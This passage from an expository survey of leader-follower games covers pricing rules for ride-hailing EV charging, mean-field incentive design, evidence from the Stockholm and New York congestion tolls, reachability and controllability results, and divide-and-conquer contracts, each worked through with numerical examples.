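*A Pricing Mechanism for Balancing the Charging of Ride-Hailing Electric Vehicle Fleets* (Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis, 2022) applies these ideas to ride-hailing companies that share a city's charging stations. Each company decides what fraction of its cars to send to each station. It wants short queues, cheap charging and plenty of customers nearby once the cars have charged. The government wants a particular number of cars at each station, to limit congestion or protect the power grid.

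The government announces a pricing rule instead of fixed prices. What a company pays at a station depends on how many cars it and the other companies send there. The rule is designed to replace the company's own queuing costs and expected earnings with the government's cost, so that each company minimises the government's cost by minimising its own. The method works as long as enough cars have the battery range to reach the stations the government wants them to use.

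Strictly, only the total at each station is unique, although Maljkovic and colleagues state that the resulting equilibrium is unique. Suppose two companies have ten cars each and the government wants ten cars at each of two stations. Each company could send five cars to each station, or each could take one station for itself. In both cases neither company gains by changing its plan, and the government has no reason to mind because it gets its target, although the companies may pay different amounts.

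This degree of control requires the government to know each company's costs so that it can cancel them. It also charges different companies different prices. When the companies send out their cars, they know how the price will depend on everyone's decisions, but not what it will be. Price forecasts are therefore important, and they could mislead the companies.

A longer paper, Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis's *Hierarchical Pricing Game for Balancing the Charging of Ride-Hailing Electric Fleets* (2022), analyses the case where the government has only estimates of the companies' costs. Because drivers may prefer other charging stations than their company does, it also adds a second layer, in which the company adjusts each driver's fares so that the station the company prefers is also the most profitable one for the driver. The case study uses taxi data from Shenzhen in China.

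Fixed prices are easier for companies to plan around. *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* (2023) computes them for the same kind of problem. As in BIG Hype, each follower works out how its best response would change with the prices, and the leader uses this to improve the prices. The method converges to a local solution, which may not be the government's ideal distribution, so its guarantee is weaker than the pricing rule's.

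### Pricing for very large populations

Computing an equilibrium for a million separate followers is impractical. If the followers are interchangeable, the leader can model them as an infinite population in a mean-field game and track only the share taking each action.

The toll of 1 came from this kind of approximation, and it is slightly too high for a finite population. If 100 users face a toll of 1 and all use 1 unit, each would prefer to use about 0.01 units less. Grammatico proves that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/N in a broad class of aggregative games.

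Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, study games that last several rounds and in which followers may act at random. They bound both how much a follower could gain by deviating and how far the leader's result could fall short of the prediction. With N followers, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 100 followers to 10,000 cuts it to a tenth. This rate is natural when behaviour is random, because the average of N random choices typically misses its expected value by about 1/√N.

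The theorem assumes that payoffs and movements between states change smoothly with the population's behaviour. Corecco and colleagues also prove the bound for a class of auctions, where payoffs are not smooth because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. For these auctions, the constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a long auction with a modest number of bidders.

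The AMID algorithm simulates a population that learns over several hundred steps until it is close to equilibrium. It then works backward through those steps to calculate how a small change in the leader's rules would have changed the outcome, and adjusts the rules accordingly. If the game has several equilibria, the calculation applies only to the one the simulated learners approach, and real followers might settle on another.

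One test was a congestion problem in which people on a beach want to be near the bar but away from crowds, and the leader sets a price for each spot. The others were auctions with four or five rounds, in which a neural network with about 200,000 parameters set the payments and the number of items sold in each round. AMID earned more than a standard auction in which the highest bidders win and pay what they bid. It also did better than methods that try random changes instead of calculating a slope. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction. In a 25-round auction, AMID needed 826 megabytes of memory, compared with about 17,000 for the ordinary way of computing the same slope. These results show that the computation works, but all the bidders were simulated, so it remains untested whether people would bid as the model assumes.

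### Evidence from road pricing

Stockholm charged drivers for entering and leaving the inner city during a seven-month trial in 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended. The city made the charge permanent in 2007. Switching the charge on and then off gives stronger evidence that it reduced traffic than a single before-and-after comparison would, because a trend that coincided with the start of the trial would be unlikely to reverse at its end. The toll game also predicts that traffic will return when the toll is removed.

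New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. Cars pay $9 at peak times and $2.25 at night, while passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars pay a smaller fee per trip. Unlike Sandholm's variable prices, the toll doesn't respond to current traffic, and it covers only a small part of the road network.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the toll, published its first results in January 2026. MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these changes for roughly the first nine or ten months:

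| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | −11% |
| Miles driven in the zone | −7.1% |
| Vehicle speeds in the zone and on the untolled highways beside it | +4.6% |
| Morning speeds on the crossings into the zone | +23% |
| Bus speeds in the zone | +2.3% |

The toll had raised $468 million in net revenue by the end of October 2025. On its first anniversary, the state governor said that 27 million fewer vehicles had entered over the full year, again a fall of 11%.

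These before-and-after comparisons can show that traffic changed when the toll began, but not what traffic would have been without it, because fuel prices, office attendance, the weather and the economy also change from year to year. The 27 million figure also depends on an estimate. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of public data, explains that the MTA counted the vehicles that entered but compared them with a baseline built from earlier years' counts.

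In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used anonymised Google Maps trips to estimate how New York's toll affected traffic speeds. They combined data from other large American cities to predict New York's speeds without the toll, then compared the prediction with actual speeds after the toll began in January 2025. They found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, perhaps because some drivers returned once they noticed the roads were faster.

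The Google Maps estimate is more than twice the MTA's 4.6%. If the two figures measured the same thing, speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the toll. But they cover different roads and periods, so the choice of comparison may explain only part of the gap. The Google Maps estimate is better evidence of the toll's effect, though it assumes that nothing else affected New York differently from the other cities.

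Cook and colleagues found that the toll sped up traffic on the roads around the zone, where economists had been unsure whether it would add traffic. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were on trips through the zone, and trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster. The gains on these untolled trips are small, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the benefit to drivers.

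The fall in traffic has lasted. SparkyData found that 3.4% fewer vehicles entered on weekdays between March and mid-September 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The count is reliable because it uses the same cameras in both years. But the toll was already in force in both periods, so the further fall doesn't directly measure its effect. Entries by cars, vans and pickups fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing vehicles, which make up more than a third of the total, rose by 2%.

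Fewer vehicles entering the zone doesn't necessarily mean faster streets, because speed also depends on how far vehicles drive inside it and how much road space they have. The city's own speed measure, based on yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its public records. The number of vehicles entering this part of Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis became slower during the 2010s. The toll could therefore be working despite low taxi speeds, since they might have been even lower without it.

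The evidence on air pollution is less favourable to the toll. A Cornell University study, reported in ABC7 New York's *New York City's congestion pricing one year later*, found that fine particles in the zone fell by 22% over the first six months. But the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* found no significant change due to the toll, and Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles, so a large improvement looks unlikely.

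These studies show that drivers respond to the toll, but none shows that $9 is the right price. The Pigouvian toll depends on how much one more car delays everyone else, which varies by street and hour. The toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028.

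## Which outcomes can a leader turn into an equilibrium?

The reachable set consists of the equilibria the leader can produce by varying its decision within its limits. If the target lies outside this set, spending more on the same instrument won't help, and the leader needs a different instrument or target.

### What a single toll cannot do

In the toll game with two equal groups, light users have b = 2.5 and heavy users have b = 3.5. As before, each person chooses b − τ − σ, where τ is the toll and σ is average use, which settles at (3 − τ)/2. Light users choose 1 − τ/2 and heavy users choose 2 − τ/2. A higher toll reduces both by the same amount, so their use differs by 1 until the toll reaches 2, when light users stop using the road.

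Suppose the leader wants both groups to use 1 unit. No common toll achieves this. The closest the leader can get is a toll of 1, with light users using 0.5 units and heavy users 1.5. If the leader can charge the groups separately, tolls of 0.5 for light users and 1.5 for heavy users achieve the target. Average use is then 1, so light users choose 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 and heavy users choose 3.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.

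The uneven split is efficient, and equal use would lower welfare per person from 1.625 to 1.5. A leader that cares only about total welfare therefore loses nothing by having a single toll, though a leader that cares about fairness might want equal use.

Separate prices also work in many other games. Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic (2010), in *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design*, consider games with a unique equilibrium in which each player pays a price on its own action. They prove that the leader can place the equilibrium at any feasible point by setting each player's price equal to what one more unit would be worth to that player there. For light users at the target, this price is 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. Their model doesn't allow negative prices, so strictly the result doesn't cover targets that require a subsidy. For example, it doesn't cover getting both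 groups to use 2 units, because the leader would have to pay light users 1.5 per unit and heavy users 0.5.

One application is a mobile phone network. Each phone chooses its transmission power, and more power improves its own signal but interferes with the others. A base station that knows every phone's preferences can calculate a separate price for each one so that they all get the signal quality they need.

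### Counting independent instruments

The outcomes a leader can reach depend on how many independent effects its instruments have. Adding a fuel tax to a toll doesn't help if everyone pays both on each unit of use, because the two are equivalent to one larger toll.

In the two-group game, raising the light users' toll by 1 lowers their use by 0.75. The road becomes less busy, so the heavy users' use rises by 0.25. Raising the heavy users' toll by 1 has the same effects with the groups swapped. Each toll's effects form one column of a matrix. The rank of this matrix, which is its number of linearly independent columns, is 2, so the leader can reach any pair of use levels by combining the tolls. A common toll gives only one column, (−0.5, −0.5), so the rank is 1 and the leader can reach only the pairs on a line.

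In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, Gentil and Bhaya (2026) prove a similar result for opinions. In their model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of other people's current opinions and the person's own initial one. Several outside campaigns try to move these opinions toward their own goals. Each campaign chooses how hard to push, but its pattern of influence is fixed, such as a strong effect on one person and a weak effect on another. These patterns are the columns of a matrix B.

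Except in degenerate cases, opinions have one resting point for given goals at which the campaigns are in Nash equilibrium. The points that can be reached by changing the goals form an affine set (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) whose dimension is the rank of B. Even in a network of a thousand people, two campaigns can therefore produce only a plane of outcomes, or only a line if they have the same pattern of influence. The model has no single leader, but the result would apply to a funder that pays for all the campaigns and sets their goals.

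In an example with three people and two campaigns, the target is halfway between the campaigns' original goals. The equilibrium is 0.54 away from the target, and changing the goals could bring it no closer than 0.40, which would remove only about a quarter of the error. Removing the rest would require a campaign with a different pattern of influence.

An outcome can also be reachable without being stable. In another of Gentil and Bhaya's examples, a single campaign reacts to opinions that swing back and forth. An equilibrium exists, but the campaign's reactions make the swings around it grow by about 9% at each step.

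The adoption game has the same problem. In a large population, a subsidy of 0.5 makes 50% adoption an equilibrium, because the payoff from adopting is then 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Other fixed subsidies or charges can make any other share an equilibrium. But all of these equilibria are unstable, like the one at 75% without a subsidy.

The leader can stabilise 50% adoption with a subsidy that falls as adoption rises, such as 2 − 3x, where x is the share of people who adopt. The net payoff from adopting is then 0.5 − x, so people join when adoption is below 50% and leave when it is above. The subsidy at 50% is still 0.5. The outcome is stable only because the leader has committed to changing the subsidy if adoption changes.

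### Announcing a rule instead of an action

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. The follower then acts, and the leader applies the rule. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) called the game "reversed" because the follower acts first. The leader is still the leader because it announces its strategy first. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) points out that an ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the rule ignores what the follower does.

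Suppose a follower chooses a number v and pays a fee u, at a total cost of (v − 3)² + u. The leader wants v = 1 and no fee. A fixed fee has no effect on behaviour, because the follower must pay it anyway and still does best by choosing 3. But suppose the leader announces the rule

u = 4(v − 1)

The follower's cost becomes (v − 3)² + 4(v − 1), which equals (v − 1)² + 4. So the follower chooses v = 1, and the fee is zero.

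The follower still ends up worse off, with a cost of 4 instead of 0, and in this model it can't refuse to take part. Groot and colleagues note that contract economists usually let the follower refuse, while the standard reverse Stackelberg game doesn't. If this follower could refuse and have a cost of 2, the leader would have to pay it at least 2 to take part, for example with the rule u = 4(v − 1) − 2.

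A rule can also solve the two-group problem without separate tolls. Suppose everyone gets one unit of road use free and pays 1.5 for each further unit. If average use is 1, a second unit is worth 0.5 to a light user and 1.5 to a heavy user. Neither group gains by exceeding the free unit, and neither wants to use less, so both use exactly 1. The leader collects nothing, but it must track each person's total use, whereas a toll booth can charge each trip without knowing who is driving.

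Even so, no common rule can make light users drive more than heavy users. If a light user prefers the larger of two amounts of driving at the prices charged, a heavy user prefers it even more strongly, because extra driving is worth more to heavy users.

### How large the threat must be

The rule u = 4(v − 1) would charge the follower 8 for choosing 3. If the fee can't exceed some limit U, the follower can choose 3 and pay at most U, whatever the rule. It will therefore accept a cost of 4 at the target only if U is at least 4. If U is exactly 4, the follower is indifferent between the target and 3, so a cautious leader would want a slightly higher limit. The leader can keep the original rule for small deviations and cap the fee at U.

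The inducible region is the set of all combinations of follower and leader actions that some rule can bring about. If fees must lie between 0 and U, a combination is inducible when

(v − 3)² + u ≤ U

The leader can induce any v from 1 to 5 without collecting a fee if the limit is 4, but only values from 2 to 4 if the limit is 1. More generally, in any game with one follower, the follower complies if its cost at the target is no higher than the lowest cost it could get by deviating when the leader responds to each deviation as harshly as it can.

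Ho and colleagues warn that a severe penalty may hurt the leader too, so the follower may not believe the threat. Collecting a fee doesn't have this problem, but in an example from Groot and colleagues, the leader's action is costly to itself. The leader chooses y and the follower chooses v:

- The leader's cost is (v − 5)² + y².
- The follower's cost is y² + v² − yv.

The leader's ideal outcome is y = 0 and v = 5, where its cost is zero. If it can only commit to a fixed action, its best choice is y = 2. The follower then chooses v = 1, and the leader's cost is 20. If the leader can instead commit to the rule y = 2v − 10, the follower's best choice is v = 5, which gives the leader its ideal outcome.

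But suppose the follower chooses 0 anyway. The rule requires y = −10, which would give the leader a cost of 125, while breaking its promise and choosing y = 0 would give it a cost of only 25. A follower that expects the leader to break its promise will choose 0, because its own cost is then zero instead of 25. The leader therefore needs a way to make the rule binding, such as a law or an automatic system. Without one, it does worse than if it had committed to the fixed action.

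### When a straight-line rule is enough

Both of these rules are affine, meaning that the leader's action changes in a straight line with the follower's. Ho and colleagues give a general way to look for such a rule:

1. Find the pair of actions that would be best for the leader if the follower cooperated fully.
2. Consider rules in which the leader takes its planned action plus A times the follower's deviation from the plan.
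3. Look for a value of A that makes the planned action the follower's best response.

If such an A exists, the problem is linearly incentive-controllable. If some rule works but it need not be affine, the problem is incentive-controllable.

To find A, the leader makes sure that a small deviation neither helps nor hurts the follower. If J is the follower's cost, this requires

A = −(∂J/∂v) / (∂J/∂u)

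at the target. In the fee example, a small increase in v lowers the follower's cost at a rate of 4, and each unit of fee raises it by 1, so A = 4. If the leader's action has no effect on the follower's cost near the target, the denominator is zero and usually no slope works.

This condition deals only with small deviations. It is also enough for large ones if the follower's cost is jointly convex in the two actions, as in both examples. Otherwise an affine rule can fail. Suppose the follower can choose 1, 2 or 3, with costs of 0, 3 and 0, and the leader wants the follower to choose 2 and pay no fee. An affine rule must charge at least 3 for choosing 3 to deter that choice, but it then pays the follower at least 3 for choosing 1. A flat fee of 4 for choosing either 1 or 3 makes 2 the follower's best choice.

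Uncertainty makes constant slopes less useful. Suppose the follower's preferred choice, previously 3, is now a number w that varies from day to day and that both sides observe. The leader wants v = w/2 and no fee, so it needs a slope of w. A slope of 4 is right only on days when w = 4, but the rule u = w(v − w/2) works every day.

Ho and colleagues study this problem in a general model with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty. A constant slope isn't generally enough unless the leader has more decision variables than there are uncertain quantities. They show that letting the slope depend on what the leader has observed can work instead, without an infinite penalty. This result assumes that the leader knows everything the follower knows.

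### Moving a system whose players react

Some leaders need to move a whole system to a target by a certain date. *On game-based control systems and beyond* (Zhang, Wang and Guo, 2020) describes systems in which one regulator acts first and several self-interested players respond with a Nash equilibrium. Examples include European monetary and fiscal policy and rehabilitation robots that work with patients. In ordinary control theory, by contrast, the controlled object, such as a car, is assumed to have no goals of its own.

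The main question is whether the regulator can move the system from any starting state to any other, a property called controllability. Zhang and Guo (2019) studied this in *Controllability of Nash equilibrium in game-based control system*. Zhang, Du and Dong ask a similar question about learning algorithms that a leader steers by its own play.

Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Regulation on Nash Equilibriums in Game-Based Control Systems*, give the equations for a regulator and two players:

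ẋ = Ax + Bu + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂

Here x lists the quantities that describe the system, ẋ is their rate of change, u is the regulator's input, and u₁ and u₂ are the players' inputs. The regulator announces its input for the whole period from 0 to T. Each player then chooses its own input to minimise a cost that depends on the final state and on its own effort. If the equilibrium is always unique, the final state is

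x(T) = W(x(0) + ∫₀ᵀ e^(−At)Bu(t) dt)

The matrix W captures how the players respond. It is invertible, so the regulator can reach every final state if the integral can take every value. That is the same condition as in a system without players, and the standard test for it is Kalman's rank test. If x contains n quantities, the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

must have rank n. The first block shows what the regulator moves directly, and the later ones show how those changes spread through the system.

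The players in this model affect how hard the regulator must push, but they don't limit which states it can reach. Suppose a single number x changes at the rate u + u₁ + u₂ for one hour, where the regulator chooses u and the two players choose u₁ and u₂. Each player has a cost of ½x(1)² + ½∫uᵢ² dt, so both want x to end near zero without much effort. In equilibrium, each pushes at the rate −x(1), and x(1) is a third of what it would be without them. To move x from 0 to 1, the regulator must push by 3 in total, because each player pushes back by 1. If players also cared about the path x takes, their preferences could change the rank test.

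A regulator can sometimes control two quantities with one instrument by varying it over time. If the regulator pushes both quantities equally and neither affects the other, the rank is 1 and it can't control the difference between them, as with the common toll. But if it pushes only the first quantity, and the second grows at a rate equal to the first's value, the rank is 2. The regulator can then bring both to any values by timing its pushes. It may not be able to keep them there. For example, if both reach 1, the second will keep rising as long as the first stays at 1. Gentil and Bhaya make the same distinction between the equilibria a system can rest at and the states it can reach at a given time.

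Yu and Zhang also ask when the regulator can get selfish players to make the choices that minimise their combined cost. They give a rank condition for this, which always holds if the system passes Kalman's test. This result is limited because the players' combined cost leaves out the regulator's own effort. In the one-number example, suppose x starts at 3. Without the regulator, x ends at 1 and the players' combined cost is 2. If the players cooperated, x would end at 0.6 and their combined cost would be 1.8. The regulator can make the selfish and cooperative choices coincide only by pushing x to zero itself, which leaves the players with nothing to do and reduces their cost to zero.

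*Exact Controllability for Mean-Field Type Linear Game-Based Control Systems* (2023) extends these tests to systems whose movement also depends on the average state. If the coefficients are constant, the test is again a rank condition like Kalman's. If they change over time, the regulator must add up the effects of its possible inputs over the whole period and check that together they cover every direction. One example is a principal who employs two portfolio managers.

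### Choosing where a large population ends up

A leader may care about how a population is distributed but not about where any particular agent ends up. *Steering the distribution of agents in mean-field and cooperative games* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2017) studies a large population of identical agents that move for a fixed time. Moving takes effort, random disturbances push the agents off course, and the average position of the others affects each agent's movement. The leader sets a terminal cost, a charge or reward that depends on where an agent finishes.

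They prove that for any target distribution, some terminal cost makes it the result of a Nash equilibrium as the number of agents grows to infinity. The theorem assumes that agents can steer themselves in every direction, that the disturbances act through the same channels as their own controls, and that a related condition holds for the population's average. To find the right terminal cost, the leader:

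1. separates the target's average position from its shape around that average;
2. finds the least-effort way to turn the initial shape into the target shape, despite the disturbances;
3. adds the movement needed to bring the average to its target, allowing for the agents' effects on one another;
4. reads off the implied price of each final position and uses it as the terminal cost.

Suppose there are no disturbances or interaction, and agents start evenly spread between 0 and 1 on a line. The leader wants them evenly spread between 0 and 2. Moving from x to y costs an agent ½(y − x)², and the leader offers a reward of y²/4 for finishing at y. An agent's best choice is then y = 2x, so one that starts at 0.8 moves to 1.6, and the population spreads out as planned. The rewards average one third per agent. If agents couldn't leave, the leader could recover this with a flat charge, which wouldn't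 affect where they go.

The leader can reach so many distributions because a reward schedule sets a separate reward for each final position. But everyone faces the same schedule. In this example, an agent that starts further right also finishes further right, so the leader can't make two agents swap places. The common road tariff had the same limitation with light and heavy users.

If agents don't affect one another, each has one best choice, so the outcome is certain. When they do affect one another and each agent's reward depends only on its own final position, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the equilibrium is unique. The leader can make its target an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will play it.

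## What does it cost to rule out the unwanted equilibria?

Even if a leader has made its target an equilibrium, the followers may settle on a different one. In the 101-person adoption game, ruling out zero adoption with a uniform subsidy costs more than 151.50. The leader can get the same guarantee for less by paying people different amounts. If each person's payment can also depend on what the others do, the guarantee can cost nothing. These results are for games played once, where the leader promises the payments in advance.

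### Promises that depend on everyone's choices

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study a leader that can influence a game only by promising payments of zero or more, which can depend on everyone's choices. The leader can't change the rules, forbid any choice or fine anyone. They assume only that followers avoid dominated choices. A choice is dominated if some other choice is never worse, whatever the other followers do, and is sometimes better. A set of promises is a k-implementation of the target if it leaves the followers no undominated choices except the target and costs the leader at most k.

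Let zᵢ be follower i's part in the target z, and let z₋ᵢ be everyone else's. If Uᵢ is follower i's payoff before any payment, the lowest possible price is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Each term is the most that one follower could gain by being the only one to deviate from the target. The leader can't pay a follower less than this, because that follower would then deviate when the others play the target.

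The leader also doesn't need to pay more. It promises each follower exactly that gain if everyone plays the target, and a very large sum for playing zᵢ if anyone else deviates. Playing zᵢ is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever someone else deviates. So everyone plays the target, and the leader never has to pay the large sums.

Making the target an equilibrium would already cost this much, so ruling out all the other equilibria adds nothing to the cost. If the target is already an equilibrium, every term is zero because no player gains by deviating alone; otherwise at least one term is positive. The outcomes that cost nothing are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

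Mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma has a price of 2, because each suspect would gain 1 by confessing alone (4 instead of 3). The gang boss can promise each suspect 1 if both keep silent, and 2.5 to a suspect who keeps silent while the other confesses. If the other suspect is silent, silence and confession then both give 4. If the other confesses, silence gives 2.5 and confession gives 2. The boss pays 2 in total, or 2.02 with an extra 0.01 for each suspect to break the tie. Offering 2.5 for silence regardless of what the other suspect does would cost 5.

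Monderer and Tennenholtz also give an example with a price of zero. Two users choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a user who has it alone and 3 to each if they share it, and a slow one, worth 4 alone and 2 shared. The users choose different servers in both equilibria, and each prefers the equilibrium where they get the fast one. Suppose the leader wants user 1 to have it. The leader promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. User 1 now does better with the fast server whatever user 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and user 2 does better with the slow one whatever user 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). User 1 therefore gets the fast server, and the leader pays nothing because the users never choose the same one.

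### The adoption game with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are the only players in the adoption game. An adopter loses 1.5 if neither of the others adopts, loses 0.5 if only one does, and gains 0.5 if both do.

The leader can promise to refund these losses, paying an adopter 1.5 if no one else adopts, 0.5 if one other person does and nothing if both others do. An adopter then never loses money, and gains 0.5 if everyone adopts. Not adopting is a dominated choice, so all three adopt and the leader pays nothing.

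Now suppose a payment can depend only on the person's own choice. Someone must be willing to adopt alone, or zero adoption will remain an equilibrium, so the leader pays Ana 1.5. Someone else must be willing to adopt when only Ana does, or she could end up as the only adopter, so the leader pays Ben 0.5. Cal gains 0.5 by joining the other two and needs no payment, so the leader pays 2 in total.

| Scheme | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total if all adopt |
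|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subsidy for everyone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Different subsidies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refunds that shrink as others join | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These amounts leave some people indifferent in the worst case. To make Ana and Ben strictly prefer adopting, the leader can pay them 1.51 and 0.51, which raises the total to 2.02. Adding the same margins to the refunds costs nothing, because the leader pays no refunds once all three have adopted.

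In the 101-person game, the different subsidies start at 1.5 and fall by 0.02 from one person to the next, reaching 0.02 for the 75th. The 76th person needs only a tiny amount, and the last 25 need nothing. The total is 57, a little over a third of the cost of the uniform subsidy.

The two cheaper schemes differ in how confident followers must be about one another's choices. With refunds, adopting is safe for everyone, whatever they expect the others to do. With a different subsidy for each follower, this is true only for Ana. Ben must be confident that Ana will adopt, and Cal must be confident that both Ana and Ben will.

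### Why equals may get unequal pay

Economists call this second approach "divide and conquer". *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when a leader can't count on getting its preferred equilibrium or can't offer different people different contracts. It uses the model from *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999), in which one party contracts with many others whose choices affect one another.

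*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the leader ranks the followers and pays each one just enough to break even if everyone ranked higher takes part and everyone ranked lower stays out. When taking part becomes more attractive as others join, the cheapest way to guarantee full participation always takes this form. If the followers are identical, those ranked higher get more, and the ranking is arbitrary. When taking part becomes less attractive as others join, payments that make full participation an equilibrium also make it the only one, so ruling out other equilibria costs the leader nothing extra.

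*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) found that identical workers in a team may also be paid differently. In Halac's version, an employer sees whether a project succeeds but not who worked on it, and pays bonuses only if it succeeds. Suppose that effort costs each of two workers 1, and that the project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability 1/2 if one does, and with probability 1/4 if neither does.

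With a bonus of 2 each, both working is an equilibrium, because each worker's effort raises the chance of success by half. But both shirking is also an equilibrium, because a lone worker raises the chance by only a quarter, which is worth 0.5. The employer can rule this out by offering one worker 4 and the other 2. The first will work regardless, and the second will work because the first does. Equal bonuses of 3 would cost the same but fail, because a lone worker's effort would bring in only 0.75, and equal bonuses would have to be 4 each to work.

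Winter also shows that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in pay. When followers differ, the leader has to choose the cheapest ranking. Halac describes a firm that wants to raise 10 units of capital from a small investor and 20 from a large one. Both could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. The project's chance of success is the amount raised divided by 30, and the firm pays a return only if the project succeeds.

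If the large investor ranks first, it must be willing to invest alone, with a two-thirds chance of success, so it needs 15%. The small investor needs only 10%, because the project is certain to succeed once both invest. The firm pays 3 + 1 = 4. If the small investor ranked first, it would need 30% and the large investor 10%, and the firm would pay 5. Ranking the large investor first therefore costs the firm less, so the large investor gets the better rate. If the firm could rely on both to invest, it could offer each 10% and pay 3.

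### Keeping the ranking secret

A leader can reduce both the cost and the inequality by making its offers private. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) study an employer that tells each worker their own bonus and the odds of each ranking, but not the other workers' bonuses.

In the two-worker example, suppose a coin toss decides whether worker A's bonus is 4 or 2, and only A learns the result. A will work for 4 whatever B does, so B knows there is at least a 50% chance that A will work. That is enough for B to work for a bonus of about 2.67. A can work this out, so A also works for 2. The bonuses then total 5.67 on average, instead of 6. With more possible ranks and bonuses, the employer can almost always pay both workers close to 2.67, for a total of about 5.33. The employer must still occasionally offer a bonus of 4, because someone must be willing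 to work alone.

This requires workers to know the odds and believe them. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when offers are private and people who get an unexpected one assume that everyone else's is unchanged.

Sometimes the leader doesn't know how much the followers want to take part. In another of Halac's examples, a seller offers a product that is worth θq to a buyer, where q is the share of people who buy it and θ varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. At any single price above zero, nobody buying is an equilibrium. An optimistic seller charges everyone 0.22 and expects two-thirds to buy. A pessimistic seller offers 56% of people prices spread evenly from 0 to 0.28, and everyone else a price of 0.28. (Each price needs a slight discount to break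 ties.) The lowest prices guarantee some sales, which make the product worth buying at higher prices. This seller reaches 72% of people, but its revenue is about 10% lower than the optimistic seller hopes for.

### How pessimistic the leader has to be

Divide and conquer is designed to guard against the worst equilibrium, but *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) shows that less pessimistic leaders should often use it too. The result covers weighted potential games, which have a single function Φ for all followers. When any follower switches actions, that follower's payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in Φ, and this multiple is the follower's weight. Chan cites theoretical and experimental support for the prediction that followers will play the equilibrium with the highest Φ.

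In the three-person adoption game, Φ is 0 with no adopters, −1.5 with one, −2 with two and −1.5 with three, so without payments, a leader that trusts this prediction expects no one to adopt. Each unit of subsidy raises Φ at full adoption by 1, so the leader must pay a total of 1.5, for example 0.5 each, plus a small margin. Divide and conquer gives a stronger guarantee and also costs 1.5 if the leader can charge Cal 0.5 for joining, so the leader loses nothing by choosing it. Chan proves that divide and conquer is optimal whenever the leader's way of predicting the followers' equilibrium is at least this pessimistic. A more optimistic leader might do better with other contracts.

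Chan also shows how to rank the followers, with the lowest weights first. In a network, the followers with the lowest weights are the people who care least about the network's benefits relative to how much they contribute to them. The number of connections a person has doesn't affect the ranking, contrary to the common advice to give the best-connected people the best offers.

### When the free guarantee fails

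Refunds seem to make divide and conquer unnecessary. *Contracting with Externalities* shows that a leader can reach an efficient outcome if its dealings with each agent can depend on what the others report. But Chan notes that many real contracts can depend only on the actions of the person who signs them.

The leader must also be able to see what people choose. The employer in the teamwork example can't, so it can't promise refunds to a worker whose colleague shirks. Private information can make the guarantee impossible no matter how much the leader pays. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, the leader wants a follower to choose U after receiving signal s and D after receiving signal t, but only the follower sees the signal. If the other player makes a certain choice, the leader must pay at least 7 more for U than for D to make U the better choice after s, but at least 1 more for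 D than for U to make D the better choice after t. The leader can't do both, even though the target is an equilibrium.

If the target involves random choices, the leader may see what followers chose but not the probabilities they used. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's solution, the leader makes the random draws, privately recommends a choice to each follower, and promises to pay followers who obey if someone else disobeys. Any equilibrium in random choices then costs the leader nothing.

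Followers must believe that the leader can pay, even though it doesn't expect to. With refunds in the 101-person game, the leader would owe the most if 38 people adopted: 0.76 each, or 28.88 in total. A leader that visibly holds 30 therefore has enough to back the promise, including small margins.

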